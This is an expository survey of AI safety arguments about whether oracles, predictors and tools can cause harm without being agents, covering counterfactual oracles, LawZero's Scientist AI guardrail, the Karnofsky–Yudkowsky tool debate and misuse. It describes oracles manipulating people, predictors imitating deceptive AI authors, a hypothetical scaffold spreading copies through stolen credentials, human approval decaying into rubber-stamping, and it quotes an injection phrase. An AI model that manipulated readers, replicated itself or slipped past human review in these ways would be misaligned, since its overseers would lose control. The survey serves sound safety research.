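In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that their oracle is extremely intelligent and would manipulate people into releasing it if that earned reward. They try to remove this incentive by scoring an answer only when nobody reads it.

Suppose somebody asks the oracle what profit a company will make next quarter. With a small probability, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real profit, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle accordingly. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anybody reads the answer. Its reward is therefore

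*R* = *I* × *S*,

where *S* is a proper score for the answer and *I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. An answer can earn reward only when it has no readers to influence, so the best answer is an honest estimate of what would happen if nobody read it. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke call the design a counterfactual oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a causal diagram: the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

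If the bank has a 5% chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle's best answer is 5%, and publishing it keeps savers calm. But if savers are already nervous and the chance without a forecast is 40%, the oracle's best answer is 40%. Publishing that answer raises the chance of a run to 99%, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found a milder version of this problem when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 10 therefore made 13 if people read a forecast of 10, whereas a forecast of 17.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for those that people did.

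For some questions, people need a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want a self-defeating prophecy, one that helps them prevent what it predicts. An accurate account of what would go wrong if nobody read it serves that purpose well.

The design has other limits. It needs an automated system that can check the answer and that the oracle cannot manipulate. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people act on the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so more frequent erasures give it more to learn from but leave people with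 fewer answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal restricts an oracle to a short list of answers that people believe are safe. This makes elaborate manipulation harder, but a yes-or-no answer would be enough to start a bank run.

### Predicting a dangerous author

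A language model that only predicts text can also cause harm, because the most likely author of that text might be dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes asking a model to continue a document that contains a full solution to the problem of making AI safe. To predict the text well, the model has to infer who would have written it. If people are very unlikely to solve the problem soon, the more likely author may be a deceptive AI system trying to manipulate its readers.

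Suppose, with invented figures, that people would write this document in one of every 100,000 possible futures, and a deceptive AI system would write it in one of every 10,000. Both are improbable, but if the document exists, the chance that the AI system wrote it is about 91%. A good predictor should then mostly produce what the deceptive system would have written, even if the predictor has no wish to deceive anybody. Hubinger and colleagues argue that its training data doesn't need to include examples of such systems either, because it only has to account for the possibility that they could exist.

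Asking for better work makes the problem worse, because a predictive model may attribute exceptional work to a machine rather than a person. An exceptionally strong chess game probably came from top human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, ended an article on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". They acknowledge that this may be a result of its later training rather than a prediction about the author.

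A model less intelligent than the system it imitates would imitate it imperfectly. Hubinger and colleagues reply that nobody should trust a person who is trying their best to act like a malicious superintelligence, even though that person is only human. This is a fair reason not to follow the model's advice, though a poor imitation is also easier to detect. The argument is strongest for a model that could write a convincing safety plan with a flaw its readers could not find.

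Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the model be given a context in which a human author is by far the most likely explanation. This works less well for tasks that no human could plausibly have done, which are the ones people would most want a very capable model to do. The safety of predicting the future also depends on how likely dangerous AI systems are to exist. If they are likely, an accurate prediction will include them. If they are unlikely, prediction is fairly safe but less needed. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues considered careful use of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They assumed that such a model would make each prediction as accurate as possible, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict.

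### Has the predictor become an agent?

Somebody who believes that only agents are dangerous can reply that a predictor which steers the world has become an agent, with publishing a forecast as its action and accuracy as its goal. Perdomo and colleagues note that any case of performative prediction can be reframed as a reinforcement learning problem, but the same reframing works for a model fitted once to old records, so it can't distinguish agents from predictors. A better test is whether the system would adjust if its forecast stopped having the effect that made it accurate. For example, if savers learned to ignore a figure of 99%, an agent would look for another answer that made them panic.

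A system that compares its possible answers by their effects is an agent whose only actions are answers. The forecaster that Oesterheld and colleagues describe does this, and so does Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle before they change its reward. These systems are therefore no evidence against the claim that catastrophe requires an agent. But if the claim depends on excluding such systems, it becomes harder to use. A forecast of 99% looks the same whether it came from such an agent or an ordinary predictor. To tell which it was, people would need to know how the system's developers trained and selected it.

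The first test by Krueger and colleagues is harder to classify. Its predictor takes no input and consists of two numbers, so it cannot respond to anything once training ends, which makes it less of an agent than even a thermostat. The selection between copies did the steering, and it might well have found another strategy if the first had stopped working. One could therefore call the predictor and the selection process together an agent, much as a language model and its scaffold can be. But switching off the selection would not end the harm, because the remaining predictor would keep making the same forecast with the same effect.

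In the other cases, the harm needs no steering at all. Nothing selected the asthma prediction for its effect on patients, or the oracle's 40% for its effect on savers. The newspaper that started at 40% and settled at 99% was only following its data. A model that continues a deceptive system's text has no goal either, although the text may contain a plan that serves one. A reader who follows the plan could do what an agent wanted even if that agent never existed. (If software carries out the plan automatically, the whole system may well be an agent.)

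These cases show that non-agents can cause harm, but most fall far short of a catastrophe. Like other faulty systems that don't seek power, a predictor won't resist correction once people notice the problem. The exceptions are errors that do their damage before anyone can respond, as a false missile warning might, and forecasts that make themselves true. Self-fulfilling forecasts may be very hard to notice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data while making predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. If a newspaper's forecasts of 99% kept coming true, people would have no errors to investigate.

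## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what its answers bring about?

The newspaper's forecast of 99% ruined the bank, although nothing had selected the forecast for that effect. A very capable predictor that favoured some outcomes over others could do more damage, because it could slant any of its answers to bring those outcomes about. Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for preventing this. Its designers want a "disinterested" predictor, meaning one that can forecast the effects of its answers but never gives an answer for the sake of those effects.

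Bengio and colleagues proposed the design in 2025. That June, Yoshua Bengio announced LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build it (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Two LawZero papers followed in 2026. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give a non-technical overview in *The Scientist AI*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

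Bengio blames the conduct of recent agents on training that first imitates goal-seeking people and then rewards results. Scientist AI would do neither.

### From claims to probabilities

The first step, which LawZero calls contextualization, is to rewrite the training data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record that somebody said it. A web page stating that the Earth is flat becomes a true record that a certain society made this claim on its website in 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if such pages flooded the internet, an ordinary language model might start to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on the rewritten records would learn more about the people who write such pages, without necessarily giving their claim a higher probability.

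The predictor then takes a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns a probability. Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(*y* | *x*) = P_0(*y* | *x*, D_n),

where D_n is the set of *n* records and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assigned before any data, which favours simpler explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new drug has a 20% prior chance of working. Its manufacturer says it works, as it would 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The posterior rises only to 27%. If the same claim came from independent researchers who would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false, the posterior would be 82%. A thousand websites that automatically copy the manufacturer's statement add nothing, because they would have copied it either way.

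Most records only report what people said, so the predictor needs a way to learn the facts behind them. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible reasons for each record, which must include the possibility that the claim is true. The manufacturer may have praised the drug because it works or because the company needed investors, and the predictor assigns a probability to each explanation. Users then ask about the drug itself instead of what somebody would say about it. This should avoid the problem of the dangerous author, because the predictor assigns probabilities to statements instead of continuing documents. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading arguments, as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally.

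The last step is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, a scaffold asks the predictor how likely some harmful event *H* would be if the answer went out, and how likely it would be if the system said nothing. It withholds the answer when

log-odds(*H* if released) − log-odds(*H* if withheld) ≥ α,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and α is a threshold that people set. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm at 30%. If the chance of harm was 1% without an answer, releasing it would multiply the odds by about 42, so the system returns no prediction.

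Small increases in risk can add up even when each is below the threshold. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of harm by 5%, and the effects compounded, a risk of 0.1% would grow to about 12%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the whole series of answers would be safe if the predictor matched the posterior perfectly.

### Training without regard to consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no update depends on the real, predicted or desired effects of the system's deployed answers on the world. The same rule applies to choosing between versions of the predictor. Developers may not choose a version because its forecasts proved most accurate after release, which in the bank example would be the version that caused the run. Bengio and colleagues do let developers add observed effects to the data for later training, as ordinary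 records.

The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. In training, it answers questions such as "if the published answer were 5%, how likely would a bank run be?" for many possible answers, and is not rewarded for preferring any of them. For a real question, the scaffold searches for a stable forecast, one that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it.

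In the bank example, 5% and 99% are both stable, so the scaffold needs a way to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the more uncertain answer, the scaffold would publish 5%, and savers would stay calm. But if a reassuring forecast left only a 0.5% chance of a run, 99% would be the more uncertain answer, so the scaffold would publish that and the bank would be ruined.

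Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to pick the answer with the lower predicted harm, using explicit criteria that people can audit. This would protect the bank in both cases. But the scaffold would then be choosing answers for their effects, so the system as a whole has some agency, though people wrote its goal and can inspect it. Either approach relies on accurate answers to the hypothetical questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this remains an open problem.

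Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance as a mathematical symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should not change how training treats a predictor. They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so a predictor with a goal could bring the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

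A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this. Left and right are interchangeable here, so any push to the right at position 5 must come with an equal push to the left at position −5. But the predictor could still hold the marker at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. The mirror image is much less clear for people losing control of an AI system than it is for a line.

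### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training starts from a network with random weights, which is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, and moves towards the posterior, which has none. The worry is that the network could acquire a goal in between, especially since real training stops before it reaches the posterior.

Let *H* be some harmful event, such as an AI system copying itself to outside servers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. The theorem uses two quantities:

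- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous share of each band by at most C_bad, so that share is at most C_bad × R_shell afterward. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper limit. The table shows the bound for some invented values.

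| R_shell | C_bad | Highest possible chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 100%, so no guarantee |

The proof uses nothing specific to Scientist AI, so the same inequality would hold for a system trained by reinforcement learning as long as C_bad was finite, but C_bad might then be enormous. Consequence invariance matters because it is the main reason to expect C_bad to be small. The safety of the design therefore depends on the sizes of these two numbers. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, and they report no measurement of either.

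R_shell would be particularly hard to measure, because a researcher would have to examine networks with random weights that happened to predict about as well as a trained one, and these would be extremely rare. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

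### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors.

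Bengio and colleagues call this a heuristic and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small only because the heuristic treats the errors as independent. If one predictor in 1,000 systematically underrated the risk of anything said in a friendly tone, that single fault could produce all 10,000 errors, and about one predictor in 1,000 would be dangerous. Training would penalise such a fault if it included enough questions about harm, as the design requires. Even so, they concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors had little effect on the loss.

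Rarity alone also does not stop training from producing a harmful predictor. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the problem to Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough, and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, someone playing at random would win about once in 10²⁰⁰ games. Yet AlphaGo beat champions because its training rewarded winning, which made an extremely rare kind of player the normal result. LawZero's case therefore depends on withholding any reward that would lead training towards harm in the same way.

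Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if something it responds to happened to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with the same loss to see whether features such as the pattern of their remaining errors distinguish the dangerous ones. If so, C_bad might be large. Researchers could try this test at a small scale and learn something from it by deliberately building harmless stand-ins for dangerous predictors.

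### Hidden goals and hidden beliefs

A common objection is that a network trained only for accuracy might still develop a goal of its own, and give accurate answers because they served that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that to cause harm, such a network would have to underestimate risks consistently across many answers. These errors would increase its loss, and training would not reward them.

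The important question is how much the loss would increase. If a network was honest about almost everything and wrong only about a few thousand crucial questions, its loss might be only slightly higher. The design counters this by giving safety questions a guaranteed share of the training, but nobody knows how large that share would have to be. For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. That result does not cover a predictor whose training stopped early.

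Another objection is that a network might contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI addresses it by having the Explainer put possible causes into ordinary language, so that people can ask about them and check whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because some of what the network represents might not be expressible in words.

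In his talk, Bengio argued that safety does not require a full solution. He expects that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor may still fail to report something it could have worked out, but its confident answers will be reliable. People could then block any action that the predictor did not confidently rate as safe. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so they would have to ask about a range, such as whether the posterior probability of harm is below 1%. That question has a definite answer, even if nobody can calculate it exactly.

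An audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan was most likely to prove difficult, and he named the meanings of these statements. Inside the network, "this action is harmful" might come to mean something slightly different, and confident answers would then be reliable answers to the wrong question. According to the 2026 argument, a word with a distorted meaning would fit badly with the many other records that use it. The argument includes a proposal to check whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These checks should catch a crude distortion, but they would be less likely to catch one that stayed consistent and mattered only in situations unlike anything in the data.

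Another audience member worried that people who knew how the data was sorted could plant false records. Bengio answered that the system would treat doubtful material only as something that somebody wrote. The same labelling should weaken the common trick of hiding instructions in a document, since the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues admit that labelling would not stop an attack on the sorting software itself.

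### Would it be accurate and capable enough?

The 2025 proposal included having the predictor describe an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect. Critics outside LawZero objected that this would make its forecasts worse, because people want forecasts they can act on. The 2026 design largely answers this objection by having the predictor forecast what would happen if a particular answer were given. The accuracy claims for this design still hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Short of that, Bengio and colleagues recommend wide margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true within the predictor, but the claim slightly overstates the case, because each withheld answer makes the system less useful to the person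 who asked.

The more serious practical worry is competition. Agents can run experiments, use tools and adapt to what they find, so companies may prefer them to a system that only estimates probabilities. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scaffold or a person could take the actions while the predictor stayed neutral. This may work for scientific research, where people could use the predictor's forecasts to choose the next experiment, but it does less to persuade companies to stop building other agents. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio recognises most leading laboratories are still pursuing them.

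LawZero's other answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail for those agents. Critics doubt that it could supervise an agent more capable than itself, since the agent might disguise the purpose of its actions. Bengio agrees, saying in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He says LawZero hopes to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies will pay to train it at full scale. The guardrail would then have to keep up with each new generation of agents, which would be expensive. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reports that Bengio also wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

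### What LawZero has built

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Neither of the 2026 papers reports results from a trained Scientist AI, and the safety argument lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm that meets them. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components.

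According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The safety argument might not cover a version built quickly. It assumes that training starts from random weights, because a model that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up goals from them. Starting from an existing language model would be far cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues suggest trying it as an experiment. Good results would be encouraging evidence that the method reduces deception or improves reasoning, but the theorem's case for a small R_shell would not apply.

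### What a sound proof would leave open

If researchers built the predictor and somehow showed that C_bad × R_shell was tiny, people would have good reason to believe that it had no hidden goal of causing the harm in question. For this component only, that would close the route to catastrophe in which a system pursues a goal nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out several other dangers.

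A disinterested predictor can still be misused. Only the guardrail would keep it from helping a poisoner. Fornasiere and colleagues say access would have to be restricted. For a public version, they suggest accepting only factual questions and refusing questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. These limits protect people only while the operator keeps them in place, and someone who stole the predictor could run it without them.

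The argument also excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. This exclusion is broad because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If nothing in the records suggested that a new chemical was toxic, the posterior and the guardrail could both rate it as safe. The predictor would then not count as dangerous, even if its answer led to thousands of deaths. A false missile warning would also fall outside the argument, because one error might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

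Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether several predictors would remain safe when they interact, and whether someone could choose the training data so that even an honest posterior caused harm. They exclude agentic systems built on top of the predictor. An accurate forecast of what each action would achieve is very useful to an agent with any goal. LawZero says it is already researching agentic extensions, which would need their own safety argument.

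## Does a tool stay a tool once it is put to use?

LawZero's safety argument covers a predictor but not the agents people might build on it. A debate that began in 2012 was about much the same gap. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected very advanced AI to be an agent and was trying to work out how to give it safe goals. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected the safer option of building a tool.

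### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports the action to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well.

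Karnofsky's example of a tool was the route planner in Google Maps. It might process a request incorrectly and rank the wrong route first, but it would have no reason to deceive the driver, because getting the driver to accept a route isn't one of its goals. He argued that programmers can leave out the code for acting wherever they can separate it from the code for calculating. Nearly all the software he knew of could run this way, so he expected the same of very advanced AI.

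Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, accepted in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a tool might be the best design, but he argued that most of the difficulty lies in planning, which tools and agents both do. To recommend a good plan, a system has to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of different actions, and search among far more plans than it could check one by one. An error in any of these could produce a harmful recommendation as easily as a harmful action. The planning may also be complex. Researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves or fewer, and they did it by inventing new programs. A planner that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

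Yudkowsky also thought that reporting a plan was harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers could try scoring the system on how people respond to its reports, but a harmful answer could then score well. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

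That system chooses its answers based on what the listener will do in response, so it is already an agent whose only actions are answers. Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out, then reports the ranking. The example shows how a careless designer could turn the reporting step into an agent, but it doesn't show that every tool has this fault. Yudkowsky's point about the shared step is stronger, because it applies even to a tool that reports its results honestly.

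He also disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a high-frequency trading program places orders without a trader approving each one. Many programs work this way, but people mostly notice the ones that require their input.

### Why would anyone turn a tool into an agent?

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect tools to lose out to agents. The first is that systems that act are more useful. People would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Waiting for a person to approve each action also limits how much faster the work can get. Suppose a tool takes ten minutes to produce a plan and its user takes ten minutes to check it. If the tool becomes 100 times faster, the total falls only from 20 minutes to 10.1, and checking takes 99% of that time. As the tool gets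 faster, the user could save a larger share of the remaining time by dropping the check.

Sometimes the person also makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. People are easy to remove from chess, though, because a bad move harms nobody and the result soon shows who played better. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents elsewhere.

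The other reason is that acting helps a system learn and compute. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat would learn more from another cat than from another dog, so it benefits from choosing its next example. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, whereas an agent can try a movement, see how close it came and adjust. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

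This last argument measures success by the agent's own objective. If the objective is flawed, the extra options may make the results worse for everyone else. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly. A neural network that focuses on one part of an image controls only its own computation, and its user can still treat the result as advice. A system that learned by acting also doesn't have to keep acting once its training ends. More worryingly, such training may leave a system more goal-directed than its developers intended, even if they use it as a tool.

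Karnofsky moved some way towards Gwern's position. In 2016 he wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also expected that people would generally be able to see how a program reached its answer, but modern methods seemed to make this extremely hard. He still thought tools had potential but was less confident that the tool approach would be feasible.

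### What happened to language models

The first large language models fitted Karnofsky's picture fairly well. They gained a wide range of abilities by predicting stored text, without taking actions, which counts against the claim that a capable system needs to learn by acting. But the same training taught them to imitate agents. Gwern had thought the possibility of a tool containing something like an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, proved good at imitating one.

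In April 2023, a contributor to the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI. But the contributor thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as possible. Scaffolding software could do this without changing the model. Developers also began rewarding models for completing tasks, and by 2026 they were selling the resulting models as agents.

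Some products sold as agents barely qualify. *45 Thoughts About Agents* uses the word only for systems that keep pursuing a goal when something unexpected happens. It classes Google's Gemini Deep Research as scripted because that product draws up a plan and then carries it out. A scripted program that books flights can get stuck when the airline changes its booking procedure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were clearly not following a script.

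Gwern's argument about usefulness has therefore held up well, although people still use the same models for advice they are free to ignore. His argument about learning is harder to judge. Developers took models that had first learned by prediction and trained them on actions, much as AlphaGo's developers had, and the models became more capable. But models also grew larger and their data improved in these years, so one can't tell from the timing alone how much the training on actions contributed.

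### A program for getting paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a story, written before ChatGPT came out, about how a pure text predictor could lead to an agent without anybody planning it. The model in the story has excellent intuition but no wants and no memory. Each time it runs, it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. It has no information about what computer it is running on or what day it is.

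Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The owner asks for a better way. This time the model answers with a short program that does three things:

1. It asks the model for a list of ways to get paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that would carry it out.
3. It runs that code immediately, without showing it to anyone.

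To produce this answer, the model only has to infer that language models can write simple programs and that using one in this way might work. It needs no hidden motive. The owner reads the program, sees what it would do, and doesn't run it, so it causes no harm.

The story then describes what could have happened if the owner had run it. It might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. In the worst version, one call to the model identifies poor coordination among the various attempts and produces a program to organise them. Copies spread to other computers, using login commands left in the owner's command history. One group of programs starts keeping a shared database, becomes much better organised than the rest, and shuts them down. The result is an increasingly capable system devoted to paperclips, which kills the owner.

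Agency begins when the program runs. Before that, the program is only text that describes an agent. Once running, it acts as a scaffold, with a goal and a routine for pursuing it. Harm would follow only if the owner ran the program on a computer with access to the model and to other machines, and nobody could stop it in time. The owner would also have to repair the program, because the model made up the name of the command for calling itself, and a misspelled variable in the printed version would make the program keep asking for code to implement a blank suggestion.

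The worst version assumes a lot, above all that thousands of ten-second thoughts would add up to reliable engineering. The story is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of how likely any of this is. Its author uses it to argue that the danger comes from powerful optimisation and that agents are merely the means. The earlier steps are now ordinary, however, and coding agents often run commands without asking. The story's owner had to do something unusual to turn the predictor into an agent, but a user in 2026 may have to change a setting to stop a model from acting as one.

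### Could many services replace an agent?

People who want AI with broad abilities may not need a single agent that has them all. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that general intelligence could come from a large collection of AI services, each doing one kind of task. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost anything people wanted done, with agents as one type of product among many. AI services would also speed up AI research, with no need for an agent that rewrites itself.

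Drexler argued that a general-purpose agent would offer "no compelling value" beyond this, and that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. His answer to Yudkowsky's example of the patient was that developers can optimise advice for the results it would bring if followed, without optimising it to be accepted. But he warned that competition might favour advice with a perverse appeal.

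Part of Drexler's account has held up. Companies sell AI largely as services, and many agents perform bounded jobs such as fixing a program, which his account allows for. But one general model now typically provides services that he expected to come from many specialised systems. This weakens the safety case, because a translation service built on such a model has many abilities that translation doesn't need, and a scaffold could turn the same model into an agent. The claim that general-purpose agents have no compelling value also looks doubtful now that companies compete to sell them. Whether companies will keep strategic decisions for themselves is still unclear.

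The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the hope that bounded tasks produce bounded behaviour, since each agent had only one small job. Drexler did warn in his report that services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and he called for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among those services.

### How much protection does approval give?

A system remains a tool only while people can refuse its recommendations and understand them well enough to know when they should. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, points out that a superintelligent tool's best plan would look more like a list of emails to send, laboratories to fund or commands to type, and would rarely be labelled "kill all humans". People would have to rely on the tool's summary, and a badly designed tool might summarise a plan to kill everyone as a plan to cure everyone.

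Requiring human approval would still block some plans. If the plan was to kill a long list of people one by one, an agent could carry it out, but people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious and stop. Armstrong nevertheless considered tools only slightly safer than agents, because he expected them to favour plans so seductive that nobody would want to stop. As a commenter objected, this assumes that the tool chooses plans based on how people will react to them, which Karnofsky's tool does not do.

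The protection depends heavily on how much a single approval covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer misses half of all harmful steps. If a plan needs separate approval for ten such steps and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, it gets through about once in 1,000 attempts, while a plan that needs only one approval gets through half the time. Real mistakes may not be independent, because a misleading summary could hide all ten steps at once. The paperclip program needs only one approval, which would cover all the code the model wrote afterwards. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* made a similar point with a joke in which somebody asks a tool for peace on earth, the tool recommends pressing Enter, and two years later only the crickets are left.

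Checking every small step avoids this problem but takes time. If a coding agent proposed 400 commands in a day and its user spent 30 seconds on each, approvals would take more than three hours. Many people would start approving without reading. Gwern gives the examples of drivers who follow satellite navigation and lose the skill to question it, and of American drone operators whose workload seemed to be turning them into "rubberstamps". These examples make the problem plausible but don't show how quickly attention fades. Karnofsky himself suggested that developers could gradually let a tool collect more of its own data, dropping particular reviews after experience showed that the steps worked as intended. This is a sensible way to save effort, but each dropped review moves the system closer to being an agent.

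The fact that a component is not an agent therefore doesn't show that the system containing it is safe. The text predictor in the story never becomes an agent, but the system around it does, and a scaffold could also build an agent around Scientist AI. The inference from "not an agent" to "safe" is more reliable for a whole system in which a person understands what each step will do and has to approve it. That person makes it harder for the system to pursue a goal nobody intended, but could still use it to cause harm deliberately.

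## Can people cause a catastrophe with an AI system that has no goals?

An AI system can be misused without having a goal of its own, because a person supplies the goal and the plan, and the system supplies an ability that the person lacks. Requiring a person's approval protects others only if that person doesn't want to harm them, since a poisoner who asks a tool for a poison will approve the answer.

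In Nick Bostrom's example of the paperclip maximiser, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible works out for itself that it should take control from people. Suppose instead that the system is superb at engineering, hacking and persuasion, but never considers what it could do with more power. Its ambitious owner divides a takeover into steps, decides when to act and when to hide, and gives the system one step at a time. Everyone else could end up as powerless as in Bostrom's example.

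In Carlsmith's terms, this system has advanced capability, and its owner provides the agentic planning and strategic awareness. Defenders of the misuse argument conclude that a catastrophe could happen sooner than Carlsmith's argument suggests, because it wouldn't require a system with all three properties. They compare the system to Stuxnet, the program the United States developed to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet could do its damage without a strategy of its own because people had spent years planning the attack.

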